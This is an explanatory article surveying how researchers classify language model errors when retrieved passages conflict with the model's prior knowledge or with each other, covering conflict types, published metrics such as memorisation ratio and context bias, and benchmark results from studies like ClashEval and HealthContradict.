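# Classifying language model errors when the supplied context conflicts with prior knowledge or with itself

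## Prior knowledge, supplied context and wrong answers

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their answers to factual questions can draw on what they learned from their training text and on any text supplied in the prompt. Sometimes these two sources disagree, and sometimes documents in the same prompt contradict each other. A model may then repeat a mistake from training even though a document corrects it, or abandon a correct answer because a document contains a false one. An accuracy score counts both simply as wrong answers. Researchers try to sort such errors into types because relying more on documents would fix the first error but make false documents more damaging.

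The accuracy of a model's final answer does not show how the model handled a conflict between the supplied context and its prior knowledge. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the common misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Suppose a prompt asks whether it does and includes a web page that repeats the misconception. A model that answers "yes" may be following the page into a factual mistake. A model that answers "no" may have detected the conflict, ignored the page, or given the same answer it would have given without the page.

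### Two sources for one answer

During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions improve. Facts in that text leave a trace in the weights. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge. Other authors call it memory, and prior knowledge is the plainer term. Linking a prediction to particular weights takes a lot of resources and requires full access to the model, so most researchers instead give the model the question with nothing else in the prompt and record its answer, called the closed-book answer.

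The context is the text in the prompt that the model is meant to use. It affects only the current answer and doesn't change the model's weights. Chen and colleagues write the probability of an answer *a* given a question *q* as P(a | q) in the closed-book case, and as P(a | q, c) when a context *c* is added. If *c* contradicts the model's prior knowledge, the most probable answer can differ between the two cases. The user sees only an answer drawn from P(a | q, c) and can't tell from it how much came from *c*.

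Developers add context because a model's prior knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for information before the model writes. In the typical sequence described in *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), the system turns the user's question into search queries and fetches documents from the web or another collection. It compares their passages with the question to find the relevant ones, ranks these by credibility, recency and topic, and has the model compose an answer from those that remain. The "search" modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude largely follow this pattern, according to *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025).

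A search about cracking knuckles might return a hospital's page on joint health and a lifestyle blog that repeats the old warning about arthritis. The model then has its prior knowledge and two documents to draw on, and RAG does not guarantee that it will rely on the correct source.

### Why the sources disagree

A model's prior knowledge can become outdated because its training text stops at some date. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of a model whose prior knowledge has Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services, while the context correctly names Matt Garman, who started in June 2024. When the context is a false page, the prior knowledge may be more accurate. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, treat the fact that either source can be wrong as a central difficulty. Some proposed remedies push models towards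 the context and others towards prior knowledge. They argue that these goals contradict each other because the designers of the remedies do not separate outdated training from misinformation.

An accurate page can also mislead. Someone who asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 may get a passage with the correct figure for 1 January 2016. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) use the term "out-of-scope" for accurate text about another year, place or entity. For the knuckle question, an out-of-scope page would be a sound article on joint injuries, which can lead to arthritis.

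Some questions have no single answer until someone supplies a missing detail. The answer to "Which COVID-19 vaccine was the first to be authorized by our government?" depends on the government, and Liu and Roth cite a dataset in which over half of naturally occurring questions were ambiguous in some way like this. On other questions, sources disagree. A search for whether fasting benefits people with diabetes returns small human studies that found weight loss and lower insulin needs, along with pages that advise diabetics against fasting. Better searching does not remove this disagreement. Triedman and Shmatikov collected 107 contentious issues, many of which have no objectively correct answer.

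How often users encounter these conflicts depends on what is counted. Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google returned conflicting evidence. Cattan and colleagues had expert annotators read the search results for 458 questions. The annotators found 115 cases of conflicting opinions or research and 62 of outdated information, but only five of misinformation. The team had chosen questions likely to turn up such problems, so these proportions do not apply to ordinary searches. Augenstein compared real web evidence with synthetic test sets and reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in retrieved text. Outright falsehoods thus seem to be uncommon near the top of search results, but most experiments insert them deliberately. The error rates from those experiments describe what a model does once a false passage is in the prompt, not how often that happens.

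### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues divide conflicts by where the two clashing pieces of information sit.

In a context-memory conflict, the supplied context contradicts the model's prior knowledge. For example, the model's closed-book answer to whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis is "no", but the supplied page has "yes". The same page causes no conflict for a model that learned the misconception in training, so Xu and colleagues advise testers to select, for each model separately, the questions on which its prior knowledge contradicts the text.

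An inter-context conflict is a contradiction between documents in the context, like the one between the hospital page and the blog. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the category to newer systems, where an agent's stored notes can contradict its written procedures. Both are text in the prompt, so this is also a conflict within the context.

The remaining kind, intra-memory conflict, can occur without a supplied document. For example, a model may answer "no" to "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" but "yes" to "Can you get arthritis from cracking your knuckles?" Xu and colleagues trace this mainly to training text that contradicts itself. Randomness in how models choose words also contributes, as do attempts to edit single facts in the weights, which may change the answer to one phrasing but not another. In one measurement reported in their survey, even GPT-4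 answered 13% of commonsense questions inconsistently when the tester reworded them.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) deliberately gave small pretrained models further training on contradictory facts. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave half of these people a second biography that differed in one fact, such as the university they attended. One of the models, GPT-2 XL, processes its input in 48 layers. Until about layer 40, the copy trained on contradictions grew steadily more certain of its next word, as did a copy trained without them. After that, the certainty of the copy trained on contradictions fell as the competing fact gained probability.

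Intra-memory conflict complicates the study of errors, because researchers use a model's closed-book answer to measure its prior knowledge, and a model with such a conflict has no single answer. Researchers therefore ask more than once. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, counted something as prior knowledge only if the model gave the same answer across several wordings and rejected the alternative. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, kept only questions that every model in their study answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

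### Sorting conflicts and sorting errors

The three kinds of conflict classify inputs, so one can assign a case to its kind before the model has answered, from the question, the documents and the closed-book answer. Cattan and colleagues classify disagreements among search results more finely and describe how they would expect a sensible person to respond to each type. Where sources are outdated, the answer should follow the most recent; where opinions or research findings differ, it should set out the debate neutrally; where a source is false, it should disregard that source. These labels still describe the search results, so a developer can learn from them how the model should respond but not how it did.

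A classification of errors starts from the model's answer, and the same type of conflict can lead to different answers. If a model answers "no" without context when asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a page claiming that it does will conflict with the model's prior knowledge. Given that page, the model may still answer "no", which is not a factual error. It may also answer "yes", answer "yes" but add that doctors dispute it, or decline to answer. Counting conflicts of this kind therefore doesn't show how often each outcome occurs.

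Labeling each answer by its apparent source is also not enough to identify errors, because that requires a standard for what counts as an error. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicts in code generation, sorts answers by whether they match the model's prior knowledge or the context, and explicitly warns that neither label means the answer is correct.

### Three standards for a wrong answer

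An answer can be inconsistent with the facts, the context, or what the task asked for. The literature on hallucination (false or unsupported output) has long had names for the first two. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for consistency with the source text and "factuality" for agreement with knowledge about the world. Usage was never uniform. The same survey mentions researchers who treat the source text as the fact, so for them the two words mean the same thing. By the survey's definitions, answering "yes" to the prompt with the misconception is faithful but not factual, and answering "no" is the reverse.

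How to classify departures from the user's instruction is less settled. *HAD* (2025) and *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) classify them under faithfulness, along with departures from the context. For conflicts, it is better to keep the two separate, because an instruction can tell the model to disregard the context. Sun and colleagues built their experiments around this point, using the same underlying facts in several tasks, so that an answer that is correct in one task can be an error in another. The tasks require the model to extract a sentence from a passage, to answer from the passage only, to answer from prior knowledge only, or to give both positions and explain the contradiction.

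The table applies the standards to three possible answers about knuckles, with the misleading page in the prompt.

| Answer | Against the facts | Against the page | Task: give the page's claim and nothing else | Task: advise a worried reader | Task: give both positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| "No." | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "Yes according to the page, but medical evidence points to no." | Right | Right, with an addition from outside | Wrong | Right | Right |

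The longest answer does well in almost every case, but it fails a user who wanted only an extract. A task can even require a factual mistake. Wang and colleagues tested an instruction to answer only from applicable context and not to correct it with outside knowledge. When the only passage addresses the question but is false, following that instruction means giving the false answer. They still scored such answers as factually wrong, which is defensible as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of failure to follow the instruction.

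Many real prompts do not specify the task this closely. Someone who pastes in a page and asks about knuckles probably wants the true answer, while someone who pastes in a company's holiday policy probably wants to know what the policy says. Researchers have to choose which kind of answer to count as correct, and part of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from that choice. Sun and colleagues point out that researchers in most of the earlier experiments assumed the model should rely on the passage.

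### The main types of error

When answers are judged against the facts, the same wrong "yes" can be any of three types of error. It is ignored evidence if the model's closed-book answer is "yes", the page correctly reports that there is no link, and the model still answers "yes". It is adopted false context if the closed-book answer is "no", the page contains the misconception, and the model switches to "yes". It is a disrupted answer if the model switches from "no" to "yes" but the page does not supply that answer. The page may be about grip strength, or may even confirm that knuckle cracking is harmless. Telling the three apart requires knowing both the closed-book answer and the contents of the page, and measuring how common they are requires comparing runs of the same question with and without context.

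With two documents, another type of error is the order flip, in which the model's answer changes with the order of the documents even though the evidence is the same. For example, the model may answer "yes" when the blog comes before the hospital page and "no" when the hospital page comes first. A tester who tries only one order will see an ordinary right or wrong answer and miss the flip.

Unreported disagreement differs from all of these because the answer may be correct. A model that has read both pages and replies "no" is right about knuckles, but it doesn't tell the reader that one of the sources contradicts the answer. Whether this counts as an error depends on the task. Luo and colleagues argue for disclosure because a user may unknowingly supply a faulty document and can catch the fault only if the model mentions it. They therefore divide adopted false context into silent adoption,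 where the model follows the document without mentioning a conflict, and flagged adoption, where it points out the conflict but follows the document anyway.

A model may also decline to answer. Every question in *MisleadQA* has five options, and Wang and colleagues sort the replies into the correct answer, the wrong answer that the misleading passage supports, any other wrong answer, and "Insufficient information". A model that declines makes no factual error, and declining is the proper response if the task was to answer from the context alone and the context does not apply. But if the model's closed-book answer was right, declining loses a correct answer. Wang and colleagues therefore include all four outcomes in the denominator of their rates, so that a model cannot appear more accurate merely by declining more often.

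## Sorting errors by comparing answers with and without context

Most taxonomies of these errors are based on comparing a model's closed-book answer with its answer to the same question when a passage is added. The tester knows the correct answer and what the passage claims, so they can usually tell from the two answers which type of error occurred.

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, use the example of which disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873. Without the passage, the model answers "malaria", but the passage gives the correct answer, cholera. If the model answers "cholera" with the passage, it has corrected its mistake, and if it repeats "malaria", it has failed to use the evidence. It might also name a disease that is neither its original answer nor in the passage, such as typhus.

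### Every combination of the two answers

The table below covers all the combinations, with answers judged against the facts. A context is mixed if it supports both the right answer and a wrong one, as two contradictory search results do.

| Closed-book answer | Context supports | Model repeats its closed-book answer | Model gives the context's answer | Model gives another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
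| Right | The right answer | Right | Right (same answer) | Disrupted answer |
| Right | A wrong answer | Right | Adopted false context | Disrupted answer |
| Right | Both (mixed) | Right | Right, or adopted false context if it takes the wrong one | Disrupted answer |
| Wrong | The right answer | Ignored evidence | Right (corrected) | Incorrect update |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Shared error | Shared error (same answer) | Right, or new error |
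| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Kept error | Exchanged error | Right, or new error |
| Wrong | Both (mixed) | Ignored evidence | Right, or exchanged error if it takes a new wrong one | Incorrect update |

In the typhus case, which Kortukov and colleagues call an "incorrect update", the model replaces one wrong answer with another even though the context contains the right one. When the closed-book answer and the context are both wrong, the model may keep its closed-book answer, adopt the one in the context or, if the two are the same, give an answer that could have come from either source. None of these outcomes counts as adopted false context, because that category requires a correct closed-book answer.

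Mixed contexts make ignored evidence harder to interpret. If the Tesla passage also mentioned malaria, a model that answered "malaria" might be repeating its training or misreading the passage. This matters in practice because Kortukov and colleagues found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer when it also appeared in the passage. The table doesn't show order flips, since detecting one takes another run with the documents reversed.

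Some answers do not fit a single column. A model may also decline to answer, and the table needs a separate column for that. *That's Deprecated!* added a "both" category to its code experiments because some programs contained both the function the model would have used anyway and the replacement that the prompt prescribed. The table also leaves out passages that contain no answer.

### What the published measures count

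Researchers have rarely measured the whole table. An early measure, the memorisation ratio, covers only the row where the model's first answer is right and the passage is false. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and swapped that answer for another name. In a passage about whom the United States fought in the First World War, for example, "Germany" became "Taiwan". They kept the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage and sorted its new answers into original, substitute and other. With p_o as the share of original answers and p_s as the share of substitute answers, the ratio is

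M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

This formula excludes the other answers. A ratio of 0.5 could come from 50 original and 50 substitute answers out of 100, or from 10 of each and 80 that match neither. Those 80 would mostly be disrupted answers. The team reported the "other" share separately and examined 40 such answers from this experiment by hand. The model had made up 19 of them and taken seven from an unrelated part of the passage, so much of the category was real disruption. Another eight were scoring errors, because the strict text matching had failed to recognise different wordings of the original or substitute answer, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros".

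Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, applied the same ratio to closed-book answers. They had the model choose between its own earlier answer, the contradicting answer and "Uncertain". This format makes scoring easy, but it rules out most disrupted answers because the model cannot give an answer other than these two.

Two later benchmarks also cover the row where the closed-book answer is wrong and the context is right. Wu, Wu and Zou, in *ClashEval* (2024), define two conditional rates:

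Prior bias = Pr[final answer wrong | context right and closed-book answer wrong]

Context bias = Pr[final answer wrong | context wrong and closed-book answer right]

The vertical bar means "among the cases where". Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, a set of health questions with contradictory web documents, use the same two probabilities under other names. Writing N for a number of cases, they calculate

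Over-reliance = N(wrong without context and wrong with the correct document) / N(wrong without context)

Vulnerability = N(right without context and wrong with the incorrect document) / N(right without context)

The formulas count a wider range of errors than their names describe. Wu and colleagues describe prior bias as the probability that the model "uses its prior while the context is correct". But the formula counts every wrong final answer, so a model that changed its answer from malaria to typhus would add to its prior bias even though it had abandoned its prior. Similarly, context bias and vulnerability count both adopted false context and any disrupted answers the model gives when shown a false passage. None of these rates includes cases where a correct closed-book answer becomes wrong when the model is given a correct document.

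That last case can be common. In *HealthContradict*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model, switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 15.3% of instances when given the correct document. Neither over-reliance nor vulnerability includes any of these errors.

Kortukov and colleagues do separate ignored evidence from incorrect updates. They write a_p for the closed-book answer, a_c for the answer with context and a_gt for the correct answer, and sort the final answers into

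- correct update: a_c is equivalent to a_gt
- retained answer: a_c is not equivalent to a_gt, and a_c = a_p
- incorrect update: a_c is not equivalent to a_gt, and a_c ≠ a_p

"Equivalent" allows different wording, while the equals sign requires an exact match. Under these definitions, a wrong answer repeated in slightly different words counts as an incorrect update, which would make ignored evidence look rarer than it is. The scheme also cannot detect disrupted answers, because the team removed all questions that the model answered correctly without context.

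*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers by whether they match the model's closed-book answer or appear in the passage. An over-confidence error is identical to the closed-book answer. An incorrect-match error differs from the closed-book answer but appears in the passage. A third category holds all other wrong answers. The paper treats the passage as the standard even where someone has altered it to be false, so a model that keeps its true closed-book answer can be counted as over-confident, while one that adopts the passage's false answer is counted as correct. Incorrect-match errors are therefore cases where the model mistook other words in the passage for the passage's answer. Disrupted answers are split between incorrect-match errors and the third category. When an unmodified Llama model answered one of the two question sets, the third category made up 13.3%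 of all answers, nearly as many as over-confidence errors (13.6%).

The more recent scheme in *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) comes closer to the full table. Lai and Huang wrote three passages for each of 3,629 questions about news events. One supports the correct answer, one supports a planted false answer, and one lacks the answer. They label each response as correct, false adoption, abstention or other error, and separately record whether the model answered correctly without a passage. An "other error" on a question the model had answered correctly without a passage is a disrupted answer, although they don't name this category. If the model was wrong without a passage and remains wrong with the true one, "other error" covers both ignored evidence and incorrect updates.

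The next table shows where each type of error ends up in the schemes that can be judged against the facts.

| Type of error | Memorisation ratio | Prior and context bias; over-reliance and vulnerability | Retained answer and incorrect update | Four labels of *FutureBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | Not covered | Prior bias; over-reliance | Retained answer | Other error |
| Incorrect update | Not covered | Prior bias; over-reliance | Incorrect update | Other error |
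| Adopted false context | Substitute answer | Context bias; vulnerability | Not covered | False adoption |
| Disrupted answer, false passage | Left out of the ratio | Context bias; vulnerability | Not covered | Other error |
| Disrupted answer, right passage | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Other error |

### Conditional rates and counts

A conditional rate divides the number of errors of one type by the number of cases in which that error was possible. A model can ignore evidence only when its closed-book answer was wrong, and can adopt false context only when that answer was right. The two sets of cases often differ greatly in size, so the error with the higher rate may occur less often.

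In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions without context and gets 80 right. It then answers all 100 with a correct passage and, in a separate run, all 100 with a false one.

| Passage | The 80 questions it had right | The 20 questions it had wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76 right, 4 disrupted answers | 9 corrected, 8 ignored evidence, 3 incorrect updates |
| False | 50 right, 24 adopted false context, 6 disrupted answers | All 20 still wrong |

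The model ignored evidence in 8 of 20 cases, a conditional rate of 40%, and adopted false context in 24 of 80, a rate of 30%. Ignoring evidence is its main problem by rate, but adopting false context was three times as common by count. A second model with the same two rates but only 50 correct closed-book answers would ignore evidence 20 times and adopt false context 15 times. The rates describe how a model behaves in each situation, while the counts also depend on how many questions it answers correctly without context.

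The published formulas give different figures for the same answers. Over-reliance is 55%, because it includes the three incorrect updates, and vulnerability is 37.5%, because it includes the six disrupted answers. The memorisation ratio, applied to these closed-book answers, is 50 / (50 + 24), or 0.68. The four answers that went wrong when the passage was correct do not affect any of these three figures.

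These rates and counts don't predict how often users would see each error, because the test gave the model as many false passages as correct ones. Suppose 95% of passages were correct, whether or not the model already knew the answer. Out of 100 questions, the hypothetical model would then ignore evidence about eight times and adopt false context about once. It would also lose about four right answers to disruption, nearly all of them when the passage was correct. Disruption, which most measures leave out, could therefore do more damage than adopting false context, the error experimenters study most, when most retrieved text is accurate.

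The difference between rates and counts also affects published conclusions. *HealthContradict* concluded that models were more likely to fail through over-reliance. It reported an over-reliance rate of 38.3% and a vulnerability rate of 31.9% for the medical model Meditron3-8B. But the over-reliance rate covers only the instances the model got wrong without context, which were 17.6% of the total. Over-reliance therefore accounts for about 7% of all instances, while the false document turned a right answer wrong on roughly a quarter of them.

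A published conditional rate may not use the denominator its definition implies. Wu and colleagues report GPT-4o's context bias in *ClashEval* as 30.4%, but their detailed results show that it gave the false passage's answer in 60.8% of cases where only its closed-book answer was right. The figure for Claude Opus is also halved, from 31.3% to 15.7%. Dividing by all cases where either the closed-book answer or the context was right, but not both, would give the lower figures. Comparing the reported biases with the vulnerability rates in *HealthContradict* would therefore make the *ClashEval* models look about twice as resistant as they were. The error shares in *FaithfulRAG* are percentages of all answers, so they are not comparable with either.

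### Why yes/no questions hide the difference

*HealthContradict* accepts only "yes" or "no", which makes scoring simple but removes most of the last column of the outcome table. A model might wrongly answer "yes" to the knuckle question both without context and with a page that correctly denies the link to arthritis. It may have disregarded the page and repeated what it learned in training, or it may have relied on the page but missed a "not" or picked up a sentence describing the misconception. With an open question, misreading would often produce a new wrong answer, as in the typhus example, but here the only possible wrong answer is the one the model gave without the page.

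When the page is false, a yes/no test can't show whether the page's claim caused an error. If the closed-book answer is a correct "no" and the final answer is "yes", the final answer matches the page, even if the claim had no effect and the long prompt disrupted the answer. The test can reveal such a disruption only when the closed-book answer and the page are both right, or when the page takes no position.

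On Kortukov and colleagues' open questions, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 1.6% of cases and moved to a different wrong answer in 21.3%, across six question sets. A measure that recorded only whether the final answer was wrong would combine these into one category of about 23%. Anyone who assumed that the model had kept its original answer in all these cases would be wrong about more than nine in ten of them, though the exact-match rule probably exaggerates the imbalance somewhat. The proportion would not carry over to yes/no questions, where there are fewer ways to misread the context. Still, a wrong answer given alongside correct evidence is weak grounds for saying that the model ignored the evidence.

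Multiple-choice questions avoid part of the problem if at least one option matches neither the closed-book answer nor the passage. A tester who needs yes/no questions can add a run with an irrelevant passage. If the model changes its answer almost as often with that passage as with a false one, the false claim accounts for few of the changes.

### Measuring what the model already knew

This method works only if the closed-book answer fairly measures prior knowledge, and a single answer may be a guess. On yes/no questions, a model that knew nothing and guessed at random would be right about half the time. If it guessed right and then followed a false document, the tester would record adopted false context, even though the model had no knowledge for the document to override.

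Wu and colleagues found that models are more likely to switch to the passage's answer when they assign a low probability to their closed-book answer. A test that includes many lucky guesses will therefore probably overstate how often a model abandons answers it has learned.

Researchers differ in how much they do to guard against lucky guesses in closed-book answers. Lai and Huang use one closed-book response per question, which keeps the test easy to repeat on new models, and they list the single response as a limitation. They also tell the model to abstain if it doesn't know, which should remove some guesses. In *HealthContradict*, 920 instances share only 81 questions, so a lucky guess on one question can affect the classification of about 11 instances on average.

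Longpre and colleagues inferred prior knowledge from the model's answers after the swap, without using closed-book answers. If the model still answers "Germany" when the passage has "Taiwan", the answer must have come from training, since the passage no longer contains it. But if the model answers "Taiwan", there is no evidence that it knew the original answer from training, because it may have read "Germany" off the original passage. The denominator of the memorisation ratio can therefore include questions on which the model had no prior knowledge.

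Xie and colleagues filtered more strictly. They asked the model for a closed-book answer and the background facts supporting it, and discarded every "Unknown". A separate language model checked that the background supported the answer. They then gave the original model this background as its only evidence and asked the question again. A model with a stable answer should repeat it, but on one set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, between 2.3% and 16.6% of answers changed, depending on the model. The team removed the questions whose answers changed.

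Sun and colleagues filtered questions by asking the model whether a proposed answer was correct. Models tend to agree with whatever a user proposes, and a "yes" to both answers doesn't show which one the model believes, so the filter also requires the model to reject the alternative. They regard the questions that pass as a minimum estimate of what the model believes, since the filter also discards knowledge that the model expresses inconsistently.

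This strict filtering can leave a model with few questions. From the same pool of about 13,700, it left 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B and only 177 for OLMo2-7B. The error rate for OLMo2-7B therefore describes a small and probably unusual set of questions, and comparing it with the rate for Qwen2.5-7B confuses differences between the models with differences between the questions. Testing only the questions that every model passes, as Luo and colleagues did, makes the comparison fairer but leaves out whatever only some of the models know. It may be better to keep all the questions and report error rates separately for firm, unstable and absent closed-book answers.

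### Why the comparison needs repeated runs

Even with a good measure of prior knowledge, a difference between the answers with and without context doesn't prove that the context caused it. A model that chooses its words with some randomness can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose that, without context, it answers each question correctly 70% of the time. A tester runs every question once and selects those the model got right. If the model answers the selected questions again, still without context, it will get about 30% of them wrong. If the tester had added a passage that had no effect, the passage would appear to have disrupted about 30% of the answers.

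The error works in the other direction too. Of the questions that the model got wrong the first time, it would get 70% right on the second attempt, and the tester would credit the passage with corrections it had nothing to do with. To separate the two, the tester can run the closed-book question twice and subtract the change that occurs anyway:

Change due to context = Pr[wrong with context | first closed-book answer right] − Pr[wrong in a second closed-book run | first closed-book answer right]

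With more runs, the tester can estimate how often the model answers each question correctly with and without the passage. The tester can then compare the two rates and does not need to sort the questions into known and unknown first.

Many experimenters instead set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word. This removes most of the random variation but not the uncertainty behind it. If two answers are almost equally probable, a trivial change to the prompt can change which one the model gives. When Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", the model gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. Some of these answers were correct in other words, but the passage contained no conflict that could explain the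 rest.

*HealthContradict* determines the model's answer from the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" instead of sampling a word. Chance in sampling therefore does not explain the 15.3% of instances on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered incorrectly when given a correct document. Probabilities can also show an effect of context that is too small to change the answer. On the question of whether cell phones can cause cancer, the same model's probability for "no", the correct answer, fell from 0.72 without context to 0.57 with the correct document, but its answer remained "no".

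The instructions may also cause an answer to change. The closed-book prompt in *HealthContradict* tells the model to answer from its parametric knowledge, while the other prompts tell it to answer from the given context. The instructions therefore change along with the evidence, which the team acknowledges may affect the results. Lai and Huang's experiments suggest that this effect can be very large. They gave o4-mini the same questions and false passages under two sets of instructions. When allowed to use both its own knowledge and the passage and give the answer it believed, the model adopted 33.9% of the false answers. When told to check the passage but treat it as the primary source, it adopted 87.0%. A tester who wants to attribute a changed answer to the passage should therefore keep the instructions as similar as possible in both runs, and include a control with the same instructions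 and an irrelevant passage.

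## Experiments with one contradicting passage

The simplest way to test how a model handles a conflict is to give it a question and a single passage that contradicts its prior knowledge. Some researchers have found that models mostly keep their own answers, while others have found that they mostly take the passage's. Much of the difference comes from which models the researchers tested, how they wrote the passages and what they told the models to do.

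Most of these experiments use false passages, since a tester can write one to contradict any known fact. These passages directly test whether a model adopts false context, but only indirectly test whether it ignores good evidence. A model that still answers "Germany" when the passage has been altered to "Taiwan" is factually correct. The tester can conclude that it would also ignore good evidence only by assuming that it would treat a true correction the same way.

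### Two early results that disagreed

Longpre and colleagues made that assumption in 2021. They counted the swapped name as correct because they wanted to test how models handle facts that have changed since training. They mainly tested versions of T5, a text-generating model much smaller than today's chatbots. They had trained these versions further on questions, each paired with one retrieved passage. After training on Natural Questions, which contains real search queries, T5 rarely gave the swapped name in more than half of cases, and it repeated the original answer in up to 20%. After training on NewsQA, which contains questions about news stories, it repeated the original answer in up to 75%.

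The model repeated original answers mostly on questions that it had trained on or that resembled them. For the Natural Questions model, the memorisation ratio (the share of original answers among those that matched either name) was 29.5% on its own training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in training. It was 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. So the model was mostly repeating answers reinforced by its latest round of training. The less often the passages in that training contained the answer, the more the model later ignored passages, as one would expect if a model learns from useless passages not to rely on them. On familiar material, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million weights to 50% or more for one with 11 billion.

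Later accounts of this work often leave out these conditions. For example, *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), a study of how models respond to expressions of belief, cites it as showing that models fail to override memorised facts when the prompt contradicts them. Yet the effect was already smaller in a similar system that read many passages at once. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that 2–15% memorisation remained after the researchers altered every passage.

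Xie and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023 with eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They first repeated the name swap on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities. In one passage, "London" replaced "Washington D.C." as the capital of the United States, but the text still mentioned the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." despite an instruction to use the passage, and the other models often kept their original answers too.

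The team then had ChatGPT write new passages supporting the contradicting answers, and the same models now mostly adopted those answers. With two such passages in the prompt and no opposing ones, the memorisation ratio on PopQA's factual questions was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4, and between 1.7% and 15.8% for the other six models. The range was much wider on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

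These figures measure how often models adopted the contradicting answer, which was not always an error. Xie and colleagues kept questions that a model had answered wrongly without context, and for those in PopQA they used the true answer as the contradicting one. GPT-4 had answered 48.7% of the original PopQA questions wrongly, so many of the adopted answers may have been corrections. The result shows how readily models follow fluent text, but it does not distinguish adopting false context from making a useful update.

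### False values of graded size

In *ClashEval*, Wu and colleagues tested both directions separately. Their almost 1,300 questions cover drug dosages, news, Olympic records, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. Each question had a genuine source text, which they also altered by controlled amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10 and moved years by up to a century. For names and places, they used three degrees of change, turning "Bob Green" into the similar "Rob Greene", the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle" or the absurd "Blob Lawnface".

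The table gives conditional rates for the six models, in versions available in mid-2024. The false-passage columns cover cases where the model's closed-book answer was right, and the correct-passage columns cover cases where it was wrong.

| Model | False passage: kept right answer | False passage: adopted false context | False passage: disrupted answer | Correct passage: ignored evidence | Correct passage: incorrect update |
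|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% |

Every model's rate of adopting false context was at least six times its rate of ignoring evidence, and for GPT-4o it was about 15 times. When models failed to use a correct passage, all except Gemini gave a new wrong answer more often than they repeated their old one. When the passage was false, Llama-3-8B also replaced 26.3% of its right answers with something other than the passage's false value.

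How well a model used a correct passage depended on the subject. Given the passage, GPT-4o correctly answered 99% of the questions about names and 97% of those about news, although it knew only 9% of the news answers without it. On drug dosages it scored 86%. Llama-3-8B scored 60% on dosages and 52% on Olympic records. Drug pages and record tables contain many similar figures, so the models probably picked the wrong number from the passage more often than they repeated one they remembered.

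The further a false value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. This suggests that the models use their prior knowledge as a rough check on whether a figure is credible. Such a check can miss smaller errors that are still dangerous. A dose that is wrong by 20% looks more credible than one that is wrong by a factor of ten, but it can still harm a patient. Claude Opus applied a stricter check than GPT-4o, adopting false values 30% less often when the alterations were the same size.

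Models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the words of its closed-book answer, which they could do only for models that expose these probabilities. Across the six fields, the fitted slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so an increase of 10 percentage points in confidence went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in how often the model followed the passage. Even on the steepest line, moving from no confidence to complete confidence would lower that rate by only 45 points, so a model that is almost certain of its answer can still give it up for a false one.

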